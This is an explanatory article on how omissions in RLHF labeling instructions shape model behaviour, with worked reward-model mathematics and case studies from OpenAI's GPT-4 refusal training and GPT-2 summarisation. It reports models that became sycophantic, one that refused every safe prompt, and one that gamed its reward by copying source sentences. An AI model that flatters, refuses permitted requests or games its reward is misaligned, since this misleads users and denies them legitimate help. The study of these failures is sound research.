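# Gaps in the instructions given to human labelers and the unwanted model behaviour they cause

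## How labeling instructions become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness in a chatbot. The judges, called labelers (or annotators, raters or contractors), follow written instructions that describe what a good answer looks like, which qualities matter most and sometimes what material to collect. A second model learns to predict the labelers' choices and produces a score. Developers then use that score to train the first model, so the instructions affect training only through the labelers' choices. When the instructions leave something out, the second model still produces a score, based on whatever the labelers did without a rule.

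An instruction gap exists where the developer wants a particular behaviour but the labeling instructions omit it, or are vague or contradictory about it. Gaps can cause unwanted behaviour in a chatbot, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests. It is hard to show that a gap caused this behaviour, because several other faults in the training process have the same effect.

### From instructions to a trained model

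*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy (the model being trained).

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer and a data vendor first agree on detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a typical contract. A labeler reads a prompt and two outputs and marks which is better, often on a scale that runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Training commonly discards the strength of the preference and keeps only a comparison, a record that one output beat another for the same prompt. The winner may still be a bad answer, since the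 labeler only had to find it better than the alternative. The comparison also omits the labeler's reason, so choosing an answer for its accuracy produces the same data as choosing it for its warmth.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single score, r, for a prompt and an output. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

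P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preference, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. For each comparison, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

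If the chosen output already scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes its score up relative to the other's.

In the last step, reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards outputs with high scores. A penalty holds it near the model it started from, because a policy that drifts too far tends to find outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. The standard objective is to maximise

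average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the two differ in the outputs they are likely to produce. The coefficient β sets the price of drift.

The reward signal, and the model trained on it, depend on how labelers applied their written instructions. Casper and colleagues called the wording of those instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice", after the choice of labelers, and in 2023 they knew of no public research on its effects.

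### A worked example: flattery

Suppose two answers to the same prompt are identical except that one opens by praising the user for a brilliant question. The instructions cover accuracy, clarity and completeness, but not flattery.

Because the answers match in everything else, everything else cancels in r(a) − r(b). The reward model has a single quantity left to learn, the weight w, which is the extra score that flattery earns. If the flattering answer wins k of n comparisons, the total loss is

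L(w) = −k ln σ(w) − (n − k) ln σ(−w)

and it reaches its minimum where σ(w) = k/n, which means w = ln(k / (n − k)).

If labelers choose at random and split 50 to 50, then w = ln 1 = 0. Flattery then has no effect on the reward, so the policy keeps flattering about as often as it did before training, even if the developer dislikes it.

Suppose instead that labelers rather like the compliment, and the flattering answer wins 60 of 100. Now w = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. That is an accurate report of a mild preference. The trouble comes in the optimisation. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives the known solution of the KL-penalised objective, on which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) also builds its training method:

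π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the probability of the flattering answer by that of the plain one cancels Z and the shared parts of the score, leaving the starting model's odds of flattery times exp(w/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is (60/40)^10 ≈ 58. If the starting model flattered in 5% of such answers, the trained model would flatter in about 75%.

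| Flattering answer wins, out of 100 | Weight w | Multiplier on the odds at β = 0.1 | Share of flattering answers, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.41 | 0.017 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 55 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 60 | 0.41 | 58 | 75% |

The top row is the encouraging one because, by the same arithmetic, an instruction that shifted labelers to only 60–40 against flattery would nearly remove it.

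This highly simplified example assumes one yes-or-no feature, outputs that match in all other ways, labelers who all prefer the feature at the same rate, and enough comparisons to know that rate. With only 100 comparisons, labelers choosing at random would pick the flattering answer 60 or more times in about 3% of such samples. The example also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. The multiplier depends heavily on β and would be only 1.5 at β = 1.

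Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse nearly the same mechanism for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. They list the assumptions of infinite data and exact optimisation among the limits of their analysis. They also add two qualifications that apply to flattery. If the starting model almost never produces the unwanted answer, optimisation has next to nothing to amplify. Even if agreement wins in most pairs, optimisation may not amplify it, because a few pairs in which the correction wins overwhelmingly can outweigh many in which it loses narrowly.

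A 60 to 40 split is close to what Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) when they graded how far the winning and losing answers in public datasets sided with the user. In HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. The figure is also 59% for Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots, but about 52% for Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

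Agreement differs from flattery, though, and is appropriate when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for more agreeable answers was often strongest in those cases. They worry that a reward model may still learn a general association between agreeing and scoring well. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, the net preference for the more agreeable answer was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The three projects asked different people to make different kinds of judgment, which may partly explain the variation, but they also used different prompts.

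In an older analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the same mathematics as the worked example. They had GPT-4 tag 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons for 23 features, then fitted one weight per feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature moved the chance of preference by more than about 6 percentage points, but under the formula, even 56 wins in 100 multiplies the odds by 11 at β = 0.1. Lambert attributes biases like this to human tendencies that developers often don't think to cover in the criteria they give labelers.

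Some direct evidence also links reward scores to model behaviour. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they drew many samples from a model and kept the top-scoring one, the model agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

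### Three kinds of gap

Flattery in the example is a **missing criterion**, a quality that matters to the developer but that the instructions omit or leave undefined. In another invented example, a company building a recipe assistant asks labelers to prefer clear and appetising recipes but does not think to mention allergens. The instructions then give labelers no reason to prefer a recipe with a peanut warning over one without. If labelers find that warnings spoil the page, the reward model will learn to give lower scores to recipes that include them.

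With a **missing priority**, the instructions list the criteria but don't rank them for cases where they conflict, or rank them wrongly. For example, labelers for a tax assistant might be told to favour short answers and also to favour answers that list every deadline. If one output is brief but omits a deadline and the other is long but complete, they have to decide for themselves which criterion matters more. Length is obvious at a glance and a missing deadline takes checking, so brevity will probably win more often than the developer would like. The resulting reward signal gives both qualities positive weights, but the developer hasn't chosen the ratio between them.

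A **missing collection rule** is a gap in the instructions about which prompts and outputs the data must include, and in what proportions. Suppose a railway wants its booking assistant to ask a question whenever a request is ambiguous. The instructions explain this clearly, and the labelers apply it correctly. But no rule required a share of clear requests, and every prompt in the batch is ambiguous, so the labelers always prefer the output that asks a question. The trained assistant then questions a passenger who has already given the train, the date and the seat. Every label is correct, so the fault is hard to find by checking labels. Shapira and colleagues prove a related result about sycophancy, that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can shift the reward between the two. The railway's data has no clear requests for which labelers compared asking a question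 with booking the ticket.

### Faults that resemble a gap

A label is an error only if it breaks a rule the labeler was given. Casper and colleagues trace such errors to limited time, wandering attention and pay per example, which encourages people to cut corners. Independent errors weaken the weight a reward model gives a criterion without reversing it. If labelers who follow a rule against flattery choose the plain answer 90 times in 100, and a random tenth of the records then flip, the plain answer still wins 82 times. More careful labeling would fix these errors, but where the instructions omit a criterion, it would only make labelers' shared habits more consistent. Errors are harder to tell apart from the effects of a missing criterion when labelers all make the same mistake, because a shared mistake biases the data just as a shared habit does.

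Labelers who interpret an instruction the same way can still disagree because their values differ, for example over whether a joke about religion is acceptable. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement that comes from unclear guidelines or mistakes as noise to remove, and disagreement that comes from personal beliefs as signal to keep. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which concerns judging whether one sentence follows from another, likewise treats underspecified guidelines as a separate source of disagreement that clearer instructions can address. These distinctions suggest a rough test. The instructions have a gap if clearer wording would bring labelers into agreement without changing anyone's convictions.

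The test is only rough. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that sources of disagreement interact. A company may also want labelers to apply its policy whatever they personally think, in which case failing to write the policy down is still a gap. For example, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that disagreements in comparison data often concern refusals, and a split over a refusal could reflect either a missing rule or a real difference about what a chatbot should help with.

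The remaining lookalike is reward-model underspecification, in which reward models that fit the same labels equally well score new outputs differently. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration at Google. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same comparisons, producing 25 reward models. On held-out comparisons of chatbot answers, the largest versions all had an accuracy of about 69%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs were used to select the best of 16 new outputs, they selected different ones more than half the time.

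Later work found the same with other models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that scores varied substantially even among ten reward models that shared the same data and frozen base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on identical preference data. Both scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

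Underspecification can occur even when the instructions are complete and every label is right, because no finite set of comparisons determines the score of every possible output. A gap in the instructions makes the problem worse. If no comparison in the flattery example had paired a flattering answer with a plain one, w would not appear in the loss, and its value would come from pretraining.

One way to separate the effects of the instructions from those of underspecification is to train several reward models and compare them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they all share. A 60–40 tilt in the comparisons is a shared bias, and every reward model that fits them well will have it. So a behaviour that appears with some random seeds but not others probably comes more from underspecification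 than from the instructions.

The reverse inference, from a model's behaviour to a tilt in the labels, is much weaker. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, RLHF pushed list-style answers to about half of all outputs, even when the reward was averaged over several reward models. The data showed no visible tilt toward lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Several reward models had still extrapolated in the same direction. This is also a reason not to read too much into the reassuring zero in the worked example.

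### Evidence that a gap caused a behaviour

When a chatbot flatters users and the labelers' manual has no rule about flattery, an investigator can suspect that the gap caused the flattery. The investigator needs four things to show that it did.

Four kinds of evidence help show whether a gap in the instructions caused an unwanted behaviour. The first is the text of the instructions labelers had at the time, since a rule that existed but wasn't followed points to labeler error rather than a gap. The second is the comparison data, which shows whether labelers saw pairs that differed in the quality at issue and, if so, which side won and how often. The third is whether the reward model scores an output higher when only that quality changes. Without this link, the behaviour could come from somewhere else in training, and Casper and colleagues note that models show sycophancy before any RLHF.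 The fourth and strongest comes from filling the gap, relabeling the data, and retraining with everything else fixed to see whether the behaviour goes away.

The closest study to that last experiment used an AI model as the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against written grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Each value had one rubric that promoted it and one that promoted its opposite. The rubric promoting social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The promoting rubric produced more unwarranted agreement in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9% against 36.9% for the opposing rubric and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The three-point difference is modest, and the team had picked values likely to show an effect. When they drew 20 values at random, the results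 went in both directions. But only the rubric differed within each pair, so it is the one plausible source of the difference in behaviour.

Experiments with human labelers cover less of the chain from instructions to model behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) assigned people to three groups that differed only in how they were trained to compare behaviour in a simple grid world, to test whether the training changed their preferences and the reward function fitted to them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is closer to commercial practice. Labelers who saw only the conversation and two answers improved a reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task, the desired attributes and annotation guidelines, and to 3.2 points when they could also consult search engines and other AI models. Written guidance seems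 to help, but labelers received the guidelines along with other information, and the study measured the quality of the reward model, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on it.

Outside the laboratory, too, the usual obstacle to measuring the effect of a labeling rule is that several things change at once. A developer who rewrites the labeling manual may also retrain the labelers, collect new prompts and start from a newer model. If the model then stops flattering users, the improvement can't be attributed to the new rule alone.

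## OpenAI's refusal training: a missing rule about refusal examples

When training GPT-4, OpenAI told its labelers to reward refusals of certain kinds of request and suitable answers to sensitive questions, such as those about medicine and law. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2023, says that RLHF on the labelers' judgments made the model much safer, but links some of its remaining unwanted behaviour to prompts "where instructions to labelers were underspecified".

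The card doesn't give an example of such a prompt, quote the instructions or estimate how often the problem arose. Its next sentence reports that an early version of GPT-4 had become overcautious, refusing innocuous requests and hedging too much, but OpenAI didn't attribute this to vague instructions. A better-documented case appeared a year later in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which describes an OpenAI model that refused everything and traces the fault to a rule missing from the labelers' instructions.

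### How OpenAI corrected GPT-4's refusals

To control refusals more precisely, OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade outputs from the model in training, sometimes along with the user's prompt, against a human-written multiple-choice rubric. A simple rubric has four options: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as an evasive one), an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal. The sample rubric in the GPT-4 system card has 18 options, some of them very specific. For option A, a refusal must open its apology with "I", avoid the word "we" and give no reason for refusing.

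OpenAI used the classifier's choice to give the model an extra reward during reinforcement learning. The model earned this reward by refusing prompts known to be harmful and by not refusing prompts known to be safe.

Safe prompts are most useful for this purpose when they resemble harmful ones, because a model can learn to answer questions about cooking without learning where to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore had its models rewrite disallowed requests into "boundary prompts", which were allowed requests as close as possible to the originals. A request for help breaking into a neighbour's house might become a question about which door locks burglars find hardest to open. The classifier then checked that the model didn't refuse these prompts.

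OpenAI also rewrote some of the comparisons already in the reward model's training data that conflicted with the classifier, and it weighted the classifier heavily enough to overcome the reward model's remaining "undesired preferences". So some of the original labels had trained the reward model to prefer the wrong responses, though OpenAI doesn't say how many labels it changed or what was wrong with them.

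GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and its responses to sensitive requests followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often. These figures compare two models, so they can't show how much the classifier contributed, and neither measures over-refusal.

### The missing quota

Mu and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to refuse, one based on human labels and the other on written rules. They started with comparisons that labelers had judged only for helpfulness, in which no user asked for anything unsafe. They then added safety data for a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

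The policy matches each request to one of three responses. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who talks about wanting to self-harm should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's feelings and declines to provide methods. The model should comply with safe requests, including those that mention a forbidden subject without asking for harmful content, such as classifying a hateful sentence or summarising a news article about a crime.

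The labelers had worked on similar prompts under similar instructions for several months. For each prompt, they sampled four completions, or candidate answers, from a model trained only to be helpful, and rated each one from 1 to 7. They could add instructions that made this model produce a perfect refusal. Under the detailed scoring guidelines, if a prompt deserved a hard refusal, a perfect refusal scored 7, a long-winded one scored less, and a completion with disallowed content scored 1. Labelers also had to make the four scores as varied as possible, resampling completions if necessary.

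But the initial instructions didn't say what share of the safe prompts should have a refusal among their four completions. A labeler could follow the diversity rule without a refusal by collecting an excellent answer, a mediocre answer and two poor ones. Refusals of safe prompts were probably also rare, because a model trained only to be helpful seldom refuses a safe request.

Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal as a bad example. Harmful prompts supplied refusals as good examples, and across the safety data refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The training set had 2,679 safe prompts and 2,679 that called for a hard refusal, so one good refusal for each harmful prompt and one bad refusal for a third of the safe prompts would give exactly this ratio.

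The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on this data refused every safe prompt in their evaluation set. It also had a perfect safety score, as any model that refuses everything would. The safety data had this effect despite making up only 1% of the reward model's training set, because the other 99% contained no unsafe requests and so could teach the reward model little about which prompts on crime or self-harm should be answered.

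To find the cause, Mu and colleagues compared the reward model's scores for refusals and helpful answers on safe prompts. The average scores were almost the same. For every safe prompt in the training data, they then replaced one less-than-ideal completion with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. After they retrained on the corrected data, the new model no longer refused everything.

This is unusually good evidence for an instruction gap because Mu and colleagues describe what the instructions omitted, how the omission unbalanced the data, how that affected the reward scores, and how the model's behaviour changed after the repair. The labelers were experienced, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and Mu and colleagues don't report that anyone broke a rule.

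The evidence is weakest on the link between the instructions and the data. Mu and colleagues repaired the data themselves instead of sending labelers back to work with a quota. Their experiment therefore shows that the mix of examples caused the blanket refusals, but it is still an inference that a written quota would have produced a better mix. The inference is reasonable because labelers could generate refusals and the instructions didn't specify how many to include.

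### What the formula makes of a 3 to 1 ratio

The log-odds formula from the flattery example gives a sense of how strong such an imbalance can be. Treat refusal as the only feature that matters, and count each good refusal as a win and each bad one as a loss. Its weight is then

w = ln(3/1) ≈ 1.10

With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a refusal by 3^10, or about 59,000. A model that initially refused 5% of safe requests would end up refusing more than 99.9%. With β = 1, the multiplier is only 3, and the same model would refuse about 14%. The repair brought the ratio to roughly 1 to 1, which gives a weight of about zero and leaves the refusal rate unchanged.

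The first of these results closely resembles what happened, but the formula is only an illustration. One simplification is that it gives refusal the same weight on every prompt, whereas a real reward model takes the prompt into account when scoring an answer. If the reward model could perfectly distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones, only the bad refusals would affect its scores on safe prompts, and the roughly 900 safe prompts that had one would have taught it to score refusals low there. If it couldn't distinguish them at all, refusals would lead by 1.10 on every prompt. The near-equal scores that Mu and colleagues found lie between these extremes, which suggests that their reward model had only partly learned the distinction. This is plausible for boundary cases, since a request to classify a hateful sentence shares much of its wording with a request to write one.

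The ratio also counts examples, while the formula needs comparisons between a refusal and an answer. Four rated completions can yield up to six comparisons, and those between two refusals don't affect the weight.

Near-equal scores correspond to a weight of about zero, which should have left the refusal rate unchanged, yet the model came to refuse everything. Mu and colleagues say that the small difference in scores made the reward easier to exploit, but they don't go into detail. One plausible explanation is that refusing earned a high reward on harmful prompts and only slightly less than answering on safe ones, so a model that always refused lost little reward. Some refusal wordings may also have scored higher than answers even if refusals on average did not, and reinforcement learning tends to find such outputs.

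### Hotline numbers and weekly audits

Mu and colleagues give a second example, in which the instructions lacked a criterion. In one experiment, labelers ranked replies to users who had brought up self-harm. Some favoured replies with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues use the case to illustrate how labelers fall back on personal biases when instructions are underspecified. Labelers in the United States probably saw a local number as the most practical help a reply could offer.

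They don't report how many labelers did this or whether it changed a trained model, so the example shows only that the gap affected labels. A US hotline number in a chatbot's reply also doesn't prove that safety labelers were the source. When they asked the model trained only on helpfulness data about suicide, it too gave a US hotline number. That model's comparisons contained no unsafe requests, so it must have learned this elsewhere, perhaps in pretraining.

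The later rules for soft refusals solved the problem by treating a reply as better if it provided no links or other resources. The ideal reply encourages the user to seek professional help but doesn't say where to find it. This prevents a model from giving a US phone number to someone in Kenya, but also from giving it to someone in Ohio who could use it.

Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits meant to catch gaps like these during data collection. Reviewers read a sample of the labels, look for signs that the instructions are incomplete, then revise the instructions and explain the changes to labelers. For example, the original request for "diverse" completions was too general, so the researchers had to spell out what they meant and keep supplying concrete examples as the work went on.

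Even so, they discovered the shortage of refusals only after reinforcement learning had finished and the model was refusing everything. As with the railway's booking assistant, each label could be correct on its own, so reading a sample was unlikely to expose the problem. Someone had to think of checking the whole dataset, which in this case would have meant simply calculating the share of safe prompts that had at least one low-rated refusal.

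If developers discover a gap in the instructions late, they may have to discard labels or collect them again, which is expensive and can take a long time. Policy changes cause similar trouble, because labels that were right under the old instructions become wrong under the new ones. Mu and colleagues had an older set of safety data with such outdated labels, and a model trained on it also refused too much.

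### Replacing labels with rules

Mu and colleagues propose an alternative, rule-based rewards, that uses no human comparisons for safety. The researchers still write down what a good response looks like, as they would in a labeling manual, but a language model applies the rules during training. According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI's post introducing the method to the public, the company has used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including to train GPT-4o mini.

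The method starts by breaking the policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a completion, such as "it contains a short apology", "it contains a statement that the model can't comply" or "it is judgmental towards the user". Mu and colleagues wrote 21 of these. Rules then sort completions into classes according to which propositions are true. An ideal hard refusal contains only an apology and a statement that the model can't comply. A judgmental refusal falls into a lower class, and any completion with disallowed content goes into the lowest.

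A grader, which is another language model, evaluates the propositions one at a time. It reads a description of the policy and some examples, then answers yes or no. The probability it assigns to "yes" is used as a score between 0 and 1. The questions are narrow because Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on specific questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate a response against a long policy. To refine the grader's prompts, the researchers labeled 518 completions themselves and revised the wording until the grader's answers agreed with theirs. The largest grader reached an average accuracy of 93.6%, while the smallest reached 43.8%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

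The numbers from the grader, called features, are then added to the score from the helpfulness reward model:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The features include the probability that a completion belongs to each class and the probabilities of single propositions. There are 18 features for requests the model should answer, 20 for hard refusals and 23 for soft refusals. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

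Mu and colleagues used a language model to generate the comparisons needed to fit the weights. They decided in advance what each set of completions should contain, which the labelers' instructions had left open. Every prompt, safe or harmful, gets an ideal completion, some flawed ones and an unacceptable one. For a harmful prompt, a typical set has one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one completion with the disallowed content.

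The weights are chosen to minimise a hinge loss, averaged over pairs in which the rules rank completion a above completion b:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

Suppose the helpfulness reward model gives a perfect refusal 1.5 points and a refusal that scolds the user 2.0. With no weight on the rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. Now suppose fitting gives the "judgmental" feature a weight of −1.5, and the grader assigns that feature a probability of 0 for the perfect refusal and 1 for the scolding one. The scolding refusal's score drops to 0.5, and the loss falls to 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.

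This loss reaches zero once the better completion leads by a full point, so it stops pushing the weights up. The Bradley-Terry loss used for ordinary reward models never reaches zero, so a larger lead always lowers it further. OpenAI says the rules should be strong enough to enforce the safety policy but otherwise interfere as little as possible, leaving the helpfulness reward model to score qualities such as writing style.

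During reinforcement learning, the grader scores each new output, and the rules directly lower the reward when the model refuses a safe prompt. A reward model doesn't have to learn this penalty from examples, so a shortage of bad refusals among those examples can't cause the problem it did before.

Researchers still have to decide how many prompts of each type to include. In the main experiments, Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of safe prompts and prompts that called for a hard refusal. Varying this ratio traded safety against over-refusal. Soft refusals were badly written when there was only about one soft-refusal prompt for every four safe ones. Their style improved once the researchers raised the number to match the safe prompts, with no loss on the other safety measures. So the method moves the collection rule from the labelers' instructions to the researchers' choice of prompts,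 where it is easier to see and change.

### How the trained models compared

Mu and colleagues compared three models: one trained with human safety labels, one with the rules, and one with only the helpfulness data. The human-label model was trained on the corrected data, to which the researchers had added the stock refusals. The comparison doesn't include the original model, which refused every safe prompt.

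Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The prompts came from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The evaluators classed 283 prompts as safe to answer and 70 as calling for a hard refusal.

| Training data for safety | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 score |
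|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (corrected) | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, a kind of average that drops sharply if either is low. The rule-trained model had the highest F1 score. The human-label model produced nothing unsafe but refused about 15% of the safe prompts, compared with 3% for the rule-trained model. When asked for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the human-label model apologised and said it couldn't assist.

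So a good deal of over-refusal remained even with the repaired dataset. Mu and colleagues don't investigate why. The stock refusals may be partly responsible, because a reward model that repeatedly sees the same 50 or so refusals marked down may learn to penalise those wordings more than refusal in general. The labelers' data overall may also have favoured caution in ways that one added refusal per prompt couldn't offset.

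The helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, has a higher F1 score than the model trained on human labels. But the score gives equal weight to safety and to answering harmless questions, and a company might reasonably weigh them differently. The safety column also appears to cover answers to all the prompts, most of which were harmless, so it makes the helpfulness-only model look safer than it is. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, an automated check found disallowed content in about 31% of that model's answers, compared with 4% for the rule-trained model and 0.2% for the one trained on human labels. A developer who cared mainly about preventing unsafe answers could therefore choose the human labels.

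The rule-trained model's lead in F1 over the helpfulness-only model is also small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. Its lead over the human-label model is much clearer.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two safety-trained models were also fine-tuned on different examples of good answers before reinforcement learning. The human-label model imitated answers that labelers had picked or written, while the rule-trained model imitated synthetic answers. Mu and colleagues controlled for this in an additional experiment on a smaller model, where they kept the human labels and the example answers and only added the rules to the reward. Over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points. When they added the rules to a reward model trained on the outdated safety data, over-refusal fell by 10 points and safety improved. These results are the best evidence that explicit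 rules can offset what a reward model has learned from flawed labels.

Mu and colleagues also ran a larger automated evaluation on 1,338 internal prompts, and it ranked the three models in the same order. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the automated scores came from the same propositions and type of grader that had supplied the reward in training. If the grader tended to misclassify some evasive answers as helpful, training would have encouraged those answers and the evaluation would have scored them well. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may be correlated. The evaluation used new prompts and replaced the fitted weights with simple yes-or-no thresholds, but neither change removes a systematic error in the grader. Their accuracy figures for the grader don't rule out such errors either, since they come from the 518 completions used to tune its prompts.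 The blind human evaluation deserves more weight, even though it was smaller and the evaluators belonged to the team that had designed the method.

On XSTest, with GPT-4 grading the answers under the benchmark's own instructions, the rule-trained model answered 99.5% of the safe questions and the human-label model 95.5%. The rule-trained model also did better in the human evaluation, but by a much larger margin, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on which safe prompts a tester chooses.

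### Where rules work less well

Refusals suit this method because a good one is easy to describe. It is short, contains an apology and doesn't lecture. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with subjective tasks such as writing a high-quality essay, which can't be reduced to a neat list of true-or-false statements. They suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as a ban on slang, and human comparisons for qualities like coherence.

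There are signs of this limit even in their safety experiments. The best grader was right 99.6% of the time about whether a completion used threatening language, but only 82.9% of the time about whether it gave a complete and accurate response. This last question was the hardest of the 21 for the grader, and it is the closest to what labelers judge when they compare two answers for helpfulness.

Rules can also have gaps. A grader that checks for apologies and judgmental language has no basis for penalising a fault that none of its propositions describes, just as labelers had no written reason to reject a US phone number. Adding a proposition is much quicker than collecting new labels, but somebody must first notice the fault. Mu and colleagues warn that using a language model to make these judgments reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases. The practice has since spread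 well beyond refusals.

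## GPT-2 summaries: labelers who rewarded copying

The earliest well-documented case of an instruction gap affecting a language model dates from 2019. OpenAI wanted a model that summarised text in its own words, but the model it trained mostly copied whole sentences.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter OpenAI language model, on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book either cheerfully or in vivid physical detail. About 5,000 human judgments were enough for each. The other two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles, were harder, and the main model for each used about 60,000 judgments.

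Labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read a text and picked the best of four summaries. According to the instructions for Reddit posts, a good summary is useful "in general", accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that doesn't appear in the text. Under the instructions for news articles, a quotation that didn't appear verbatim in the article was also a fault. OpenAI also supplied about 100 example comparisons.

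Neither version of the instructions mentions copying. Ziegler and colleagues write that they also told labelers to penalise redundancy, but the instructions don't include this, so perhaps the examples conveyed it.

### How much the model copied

| Training | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 as it was) | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
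| RLHF | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation of human summaries | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

These copying rates come from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper. The rates for human-written summaries were 1.1% for Reddit and 3.3% for news. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

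The RLHF model copied selectively. It reused the first three words of the source in 28% of its Reddit summaries, but in only 0.2% of those for posts that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but GPT-2 without RLHF also skipped these openings, so the reward model may have learned only to score copied text highly.

### Why copying won

A sentence copied from an article is nearly always true to the article. Before this training, GPT-2's summaries were accurate only a fifth of the time. If its errors were independent, the three summaries compared with a copied one would all be inaccurate in about half of comparisons. A careful labeler following the instructions would then correctly choose the copy, so training reinforced copying.

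Copied sentences are also quick to check, because a labeler only has to match them to the source instead of reading it and testing each claim in a paraphrase against it. OpenAI suspected that labelers had settled on the simple rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

The reward for copying need not have been large. On news articles, the rise from 8.3% to 97.5% multiplies the odds of a copied sentence by about 430. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for this task, so the formula from the flattery example requires a lead in reward of

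ln(430) × 0.1 ≈ 0.61

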